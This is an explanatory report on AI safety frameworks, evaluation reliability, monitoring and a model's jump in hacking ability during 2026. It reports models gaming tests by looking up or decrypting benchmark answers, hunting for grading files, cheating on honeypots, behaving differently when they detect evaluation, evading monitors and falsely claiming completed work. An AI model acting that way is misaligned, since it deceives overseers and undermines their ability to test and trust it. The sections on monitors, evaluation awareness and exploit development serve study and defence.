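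Decisions also depend more on judgement. An internal advisory group settles unclear cases and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

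### How outsiders graded the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

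Microsoft received 75% for evaluation frequency. It had committed to assess its models at least every six months, but had not tied the interval to effective compute. A compute trigger would prompt a test if a developer trained a much larger model between scheduled tests, but on its own it could miss what an old model can do with a new scaffold.

Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Such commitments matter more for catching unexpected abilities than how often a company tests, because frequent tests for hacking and biological weapons will not reveal other kinds of danger. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often qualified important actions with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

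The scores measure written commitments, not their quality or what companies do in practice. The comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades also sets a high standard. Still, the wording of these policies matters more now that laws refer to them.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

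Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models together, along with any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. At a minimum, the internal models covered include those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must assess the overall risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

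When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish how the model changes the last report's analysis. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the policy covers the model. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 19% in 30 days, so this delay is small. However, the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be some time after staff begin to use the model.

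The change addresses part of METR's argument, because Anthropic may now have to report publicly on a dangerous model that it never releases. A report on overall risk can also cover weak safeguards or several models in use at once, which a pass-or-fail result for one model omits. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They receive a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

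Anthropic gave up a good deal of clarity in return. The policy no longer includes the fourfold compute trigger. Each Risk Report must include test results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those results may be. The company could publish a new report on time using old test results for an old model, even if better scaffolds had appeared since the test.

The consequences of a bad result are also less certain. Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The new policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model only in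 certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both points are reasonable. If nobody can measure a threshold, it is unclear what the company should do, but a published threshold with a fixed consequence lets outsiders say in advance what it ought to do. With a Risk Report, outsiders mostly have to judge the company's reasoning afterwards. METR's criticism of the August report, described earlier, shows that this can be useful, but it came after Anthropic had made its assessment.

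The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses capability levels as thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, the company added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic also kept thresholds, but they play a smaller part in its decisions. By July it had revised its new policy four times. In one revision, it clarified that "two years of progress in one" meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

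Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. The model's *System Card* (2026) puts less weight on whether each test result rules a dangerous ability in or out. Anthropic instead judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, but acknowledged that it relied increasingly on subjective judgement. It found problems in its safety processes only after staff had begun to use the model. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public, largely because of its hacking abilities, though the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require that decision.

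## Why test results became harder to trust, 2025–2026

Anthropic came to rely more on subjective judgement partly because its tests had become less informative. By 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks. Copies of the questions had spread across the internet, where models could learn or look up the answers. Models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and outside evaluators had less time to study each model before its release.

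### Saturation

Cybench is a collection of tasks from hacking competitions. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic ran. The test is therefore saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can do tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage.

In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a perfect score puts no upper limit on a model's estimated ability, because a higher ability always fits the score better. Models of different abilities could easily all get full marks. On 40 tasks of equal difficulty, with a = 1 in the formula, a model four units above that difficulty gets a perfect score 48% of the time, one five units above 76%, and one six units above 91%.

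A saturated test can also hide a capability jump. If the old model scored 95% and the new one scores 100%, the gain looks like five points however large it really is.

Anthropic has increasingly judged capability by trends and by reports from staff who use the models. Few benchmarks were still hard enough to inform the trends, and METR had found that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

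Harder tests are expensive to write. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the testing company EquiStamp had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. The company's head, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that price, forty tasks would cost $2 million to $4 million. The tasks would also soon become less useful, because responsible testers would have to report the flaws so that the software's makers could fix them, and later models could then learn the published details.

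### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Developers gather much of their training text by crawling the web, where benchmark questions appear in code repositories, research papers and forum discussions, often with solutions. Anthropic does not let its crawler open pages that require a password, but the crawler can still collect a question that somebody has copied to an open page. Developers also train on text written by other models, which can contain answers those models memorised.

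Models with web access can find the answers during a test. The American standards agency NIST cites a case in which the company Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to BrowseComp, a web research test, and to decrypt the test's data instead of doing the research.

Even modest contamination noticeably raises a score. If a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. A competitor that solves 65% without having memorised any answers would rank below it.

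The usual way to check whether a model was trained on a test is to search the training data for passages from it. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for three random 50-character pieces of each question, and compared the model's overall score with its score on the questions that had no match. This method misses translations and paraphrases. Some benchmarks therefore include a "canary", a unique random string, in every file. Developers can filter out documents that contain the string, but this misses copies without it. A model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

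A third check is to write new questions of the same kind. If the new questions are no harder but the model does much worse on them, it has probably memorised some of the old ones. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for contamination on tests of software repair, chart reading and answering questions that include images. It also used a blocklist when it ran Humanity's Last Exam as a web search test.

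Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is on capability tests, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it also makes a model look better behaved than it is on safety tests. A model that has learned to refuse the prompts in AdvBench may still answer a new request for the same information. Training text that describes safety tests may also help a model recognise when it is taking one.

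### Evaluation awareness in written reasoning

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that it can lead a model to underperform on a capability test, or to appear safer and more cooperative on a safety test than it really is.

The simplest measure is the awareness rate, which is the share of transcripts in which the reasoning a model writes before it answers mentions that it might be in a test. Testers run the model through a set of scenarios, and people or a second model mark the transcripts that qualify. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models also reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for the file containing the grading program.

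Apollo Research, the evaluation company that Marius Hobbhahn runs, later received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it saw so much awareness that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost none to near American levels within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research scored one of them, Kimi K2.6, at 60%.

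The increase has not been steady. Apollo found awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a snapshot of the earlier GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The fall is hard to interpret because the newer model may notice fewer tests or may write about them less. Rates from different laboratories are not comparable either, because obviously artificial scenarios produce more suspicion than realistic ones.

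### Awareness that a model does not write down

To detect unwritten awareness, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers that the network calculates at each layer as it processes text. They record the activations x for many passages that come from tests and many that do not, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe:

probability that the passage is from a test = σ(w · x + b)

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant. If the probe also works on passages it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that separates tests from ordinary use. Failure First's *Can you catch an AI that knows it's being watched* summarises a study that applied such probes to 15 models and found that larger models recognised tests better. Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in words.

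A probe may pick up something that accompanies tests, such as invented company names, rather than the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers therefore change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. If v is the direction associated with awareness, scaled to length 1, they can replace an activation vector x with x − (v · x)v, which removes the part of x along v. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed awareness and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the change can also disturb other processing in the model.

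Anthropic estimated that in 29% of test transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. The model did not necessarily believe this or behave differently in all of those cases, but a tester who read only its written reasoning would have missed much of this awareness.

The rule of three shows how the 29% figure could affect a safety test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials and, in the worst case, would never misbehave when it suspected a test. The 870 trials in which it was suspicious then provide no evidence. With only the other 2,130 counted, the upper limit on the failure rate rises slightly, from 0.1% to 0.14%. However, suspicion is unlikely to be spread evenly. A scenario designed to elicit catastrophic behavior may look much more like a test than a routine coding task does. If the model were suspicious in 95% of those trials, only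 150 out of 3,000 would count, and the limit would rise to 2%.

### What a model thinks the test is for

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. In the tests, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, and the researchers looked for comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was about.

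The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective greatly raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one greatly lowered it. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, by the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test concerned respect for warnings, and 18% when told that it concerned prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A likely explanation is that a model looking out for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

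A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model on a "honeypot", a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in the scoring of a separate programming task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison with and without the line used only one honeypot. The line also hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's.

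Together these experiments show that models can behave either better or worse in real use than in tests, depending on the model and on what it infers about the examiner's purpose. Developers therefore can't correct scores with a single adjustment, as they could if every model behaved 20% worse in real use.

OpenAI followed with a general account, *How we measure alignment* (2026), on December 3. It describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators look for misbehaviour, and explains where each method falls short. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI observed more evaluation awareness in each new generation of its models. A scenario that seemed real to one model may therefore look staged to the next, so a test of behaviour can go out of date even if nobody publishes it and no model gets a perfect score. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models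 increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test.

### Less time and access for outside testers

More realistic tests take longer to build and run, but some outside evaluators told Axios that they were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a usage cap. Larger tests also used more computing, which made them too expensive for some groups.

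A limit on tokens per minute can restrict testing as much as a deadline. Suppose a tester wants to make ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, with 20 million tokens per attempt. At a million tokens a minute, this takes 14 days. In four days, the tester could make fewer than three attempts at each task. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail all three attempts 73% of the time, compared with 35% for ten attempts. The tester could cut the tokens per attempt instead, but that could miss the many hacking abilities that larger token budgets reveal.

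Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose who sees their unreleased models, so evaluators who want access have a reason to avoid conflict with them. This does not prove that anyone has softened a finding, but readers cannot tell what a stricter evaluator would have asked for. Access has improved in some cases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the non-profit laboratory's November 2026 agreement to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining its alignment tests.

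Government testing also slowed because the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after AI agents acted against real people during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. The agents had internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting that access makes the tests safer to run but can also make them less realistic and give the model another clue that it is being tested.

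### Evidence from real use

Continuous evaluation solves none of these problems if it only repeats the same tests. If a developer ran Cybench on Mythos Preview every month, the model would probably get a perfect score each time. Real use provides new evidence because requests keep changing, most have no published answer, and there is no test for the model to recognise.

Customers' conversations with a model are better evidence of what it tends to do than of what it can do, because few customers ask a model to attack a computer network, and safeguards should stop those who do. Developers therefore still need demanding capability tests. Outsiders may also find these private conversations even harder to obtain than access to the model.

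OpenAI has tried to get some of this evidence before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations from a recent model, with identifying details removed. Researchers keep the earlier part of each conversation and have the new model write the next reply. This makes the test more representative of real use and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But people wrote those requests for the older model, so the test includes few requests for things only the new model can do, which are the ones that matter most after a capability jump.

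Once a model is in use, developers depend on monitors. A monitor is often another language model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, reasoning and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

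In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. They warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI developed. AISI then tracked the properties relevant to monitoring in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace that reasoning as a source of evidence. A model can behave better and also be harder to monitor, a combination that Axios discussed in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) when OpenAI released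 GPT-6 Astra.

The loss of visible reasoning affects both monitoring and tests, because testers also use that reasoning to measure evaluation awareness. This loss can also make a system look safer over time. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions every month, and a monitor catches 90% of them in January but only 60% in June. Recorded incidents fall from 90 to 60, although the agents behave as before.

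A developer can guard against this error by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the records and counting how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds 60% of them and also detects 60 real incidents, the developer can estimate that about 100 real incidents occurred. The correction works only if the planted examples are as hard to spot as the real ones. AISI considers the limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood.

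## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability, April 2026

Anthropic's hacking tests were already close to saturation when the company trained Claude Mythos Preview, which proved much better at breaking into software than any of its earlier models. Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities, so Anthropic added a 24-hour internal review before opening the model to its staff on February 24, 2026. Over the next six weeks, researchers used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

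On April 7, Anthropic announced the model but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that could use the model to find and repair flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to give it only to a small group of companies.

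### Where the ability came from

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which they attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because finding a flaw and repairing it both require working out what a program will do with unusual input. But training without that explicit aim could still have included security material. Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming, and outsiders cannot inspect the data to see how much of it concerned security.

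Anthropic noticed the gain because it regularly ran hacking tests on its models, but public knowledge lagged. In March, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model, was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6 but not of the model Anthropic's staff were already using.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or input that uses it. A flaw the model found in the video software FFmpeg illustrates the difference. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It first fills the table with the number 65,535, meaning "no owner". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536, one of which will have the number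 65,535. The software then treats an empty entry as a real neighbour and writes data outside its own memory. The flaw had been there for 16 years, and automated tests had run the line of code five million times without catching it. But Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use the flaw to do more than crash the program.

Mythos Preview improved much more at writing exploits than at reproducing known flaws:

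| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Cause the worst possible crash at about 7,000 entry points in open-source software | no full takeovers | 10 full takeovers |
| ExploitBench | Run an attacker's code using 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | none | 21 |
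| ExploitGym | Run an attacker's code using 898 flaws, within two hours each | 15 | 157 |

A tester with only the CyberGym score would have seen a moderate improvement. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI notes that a later system card revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which made the improvement smaller, and suspects that the best models are near the highest score the test allows.

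In the Firefox test, the model had five attempts with each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, or 250 attempts in all. It had to copy a secret file, which requires running code that a web page should never be able to run. The testers removed the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such an attack, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

Almost all the successes used the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two flaws. It had apparently identified them as the most promising and wasted its attempts on them, though it could not exploit them. Its original score therefore understated its ability, and nobody would have found out why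 without changing the test.

Ten takeovers in 7,000 OSS-Fuzz runs is a rate of only 0.14%. But Opus 4.6 had none in the same number of runs, which puts its rate below about 0.04% by the rule of three, if the runs are independent. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker needs only one takeover of an important program.

Anthropic did not have the last two tests when it decided how to release the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit test had been hard enough. They published the new results on May 22, more than 12 weeks after staff began to use the model. Only one other model ran an attacker's code on ExploitBench. It did so with two of the 41 flaws and needed a proprietary scaffold.

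### A complete attack on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Each task tests a single skill, such as breaking into one program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

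The 32-step network attack tests whether a model can combine such skills. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must take over all of it using at most 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Three successes against none is only modest evidence of a real difference between the two models. If they were equally good and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time by chance. The average number of steps is further evidence that the difference is real.

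In the calculation with 32 equal, independent steps, an average of 16 completed steps corresponds to a reliability of about 95.3% per step and a 21% chance of finishing. An average of 22 corresponds to 97.6% and a 46% chance. With a 21% chance per run, Opus 4.6 would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. Both models' results are therefore roughly compatible with a gain of only two or three percentage points in reliability per step. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the first completed attack could have happened without a sudden change in the underlying skills.

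The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, few of the usual defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In a separate test by an outside group, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

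The model also failed on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

This limit lasted about a month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported tests of a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given this stronger snapshot to its partners on April 7. The institute's first report had therefore described a weaker version than the partners were already using, and a certificate based on that report would have been out of date on the day Anthropic announced the model.

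### How much of a jump it was

The institute described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving". In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months by the firm Lyptus Research. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, also argues that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was itself a notable jump.

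A careful observer would have expected the next model to be better, but not by this much. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and if task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a third in the two months to April. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, were well above that trend. AISI could not measure how far above, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

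Epoch AI made the best attempt to measure the jump. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly about exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the trend would have put such a model around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

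The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models with downloadable weights on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system and argues that expert-designed software around a model matters more than the model. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE gave the models the relevant code, context and hints about what to look for.

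Giving the small models the right piece of code removed much of the work, because they no longer had to search for the flaw before explaining it. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

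Two other pieces of evidence support the sceptics. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's credits had paid for a lot of extra searching. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the better model from that of the larger budget.

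The sceptics' case is weakest on exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers AISLE's experiments and a second attempt at replication, and neither rules out that Mythos Preview is better at building usable attacks. Overall, the model was a large advance in writing exploits but perhaps only a modest one in finding flaws. The jump is still dangerous, because many flaws were already known but few people could exploit them. Two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning.

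### Why safeguards have to start early

Three kinds of protection matter once a model can do this: guarding its weights, limiting who can use it, and repairing the software it could attack. All three take time, and the ability may exist before anyone has measured it.

Security for the weights has to come first, for the reasons METR gave in 2025. If thieves had copied the weights in March, they would have had the model before the public knew what it could do.

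Anthropic could limit access to the model quickly by not selling it, but making it safe enough for wider use took longer. The company planned to use classifiers to recognise three kinds of request: clearly malicious work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and ordinary security work such as looking for flaws. For the first partners, it monitored these requests without blocking them, so defenders could work freely. In June, Anthropic reported that breaking the cyber safeguards on the successor models was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

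Repairs were the slowest step, and users have to install each one after it is released. By April 7, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's contractors check the most serious reports by hand before sending them on, so that volunteers who maintain free software do not receive thousands of doubtful warnings at once. They had reviewed 198 reports by the announcement and agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89% of cases. At a rate of 200 reports a month, checking 2,000 would take ten months.

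| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff began to use the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Wide use inside Anthropic begins | 0 |
| April 7 | Announcement and restricted release | 42 |
| May 22 | Results on harder exploit tests | 87 |
| June 9 | Release of the successor, Claude Mythos 5 | 105 |
| August 20 | Last day for Anthropic to publish details of a flaw it reported on April 7 | 177 |

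The last row follows from Anthropic's rule to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it. Until then, readers could not check most of its claims. To make some of them checkable later, Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that gives the same code. Readers will be able to confirm that Anthropic had those reports in April, but not that it had thousands of others.

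If defenders learn of an ability on day *m* and need *L* days to prepare, and attackers get a comparable model on day *a*, defenders are exposed for *m* + *L* − *a* days, or zero if that number is negative. Suppose defenders learned of the ability on April 7 and needed 135 days to prepare. A public release that day would have exposed them for all 135 days. The restricted release postponed day *a* until someone else offered a similar model.

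That can happen quickly. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten runs, matching the first snapshot AISI tested. Models with downloadable weights are a greater concern, because users can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. With a four-month gap, defenders in the example would be exposed for about 13 days, and with a seven-month gap they would finish 11 weeks early. AISI warned that the gap might change after a jump this large. Cheng and colleagues estimated in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to 12 months.

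Waiting another month for a better measurement adds up to 30 days of exposure. This gives developers and defenders reason to act on weak signals, such as a trend or early training results, before a test confirms the ability.

Critics can object that many weak signals are false alarms and that precautions are burdensome. Epoch AI reports that sceptics also pointed to GPT-5.5, whose launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But some precautions are more burdensome than others. Keeping a useful model from the public for months denies people its benefits, which is hard to justify if the danger turns out to be small, whereas repairing flaws faster is worthwhile whichever model finds them. Defenders did not need to wait for Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had already found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. If the sceptics are right that older models find flaws almost as well, defenders could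 have started months before April.

They also need to install repairs faster, because attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was. On March 26, the developers of the FreeBSD operating system published a warning about a flaw that Claude had helped to find. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that the security firm asked Claude for an exploit three days later and, after about eight hours, had one that took complete control of a machine. Carlini and colleagues advise users to switch on automatic updates and treat security repairs as urgent.

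### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, Calif used AI to build working exploits and warned the PHP Foundation. The 2024 judgement that the bugs could not be exploited was a kind of one-off certification, and it stopped being true when attackers' methods improved, although the code had not changed.

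The maintainers planned to publish the patches and the details of the flaws together, but the details leaked first (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). PHP released the patches on October 21. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. Operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*).

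Whittaker concluded that a wave of mass break-ins had largely been averted, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* had found no sign of one by late October. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack, probably by a group linked to China, that took full control of 25 servers. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the rapid response worked. Arghire found in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, so releasing the patches did not by itself protect them.

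## Failures found in training and internal use, 2026

Anthropic learned how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack software by testing it. Predicting what the model would do on its own initiative once staff gave it real work was harder. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered serious misbehaviour only after they had set a model to work, though in two cases that work was itself a test. OpenAI also held models back because of bad test results. The year's events therefore suggest that testing before use is worthwhile but not enough on its own.

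### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as it had done well enough in tests during training. Staff could then run it as a coding agent on company systems, sometimes with little human approval of its actions. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from such work for 24 hours. Only a small group had access, while specialists in alignment (making models act as people intend), in the inner workings of models and in security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They included:

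- an automated audit, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke misbehaviour
- an audit of a version in which researchers had suppressed evaluation awareness
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests to Anthropic's internal coding agents
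- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with its developers' aims, and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. The model had refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have performed steps it had not or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong.

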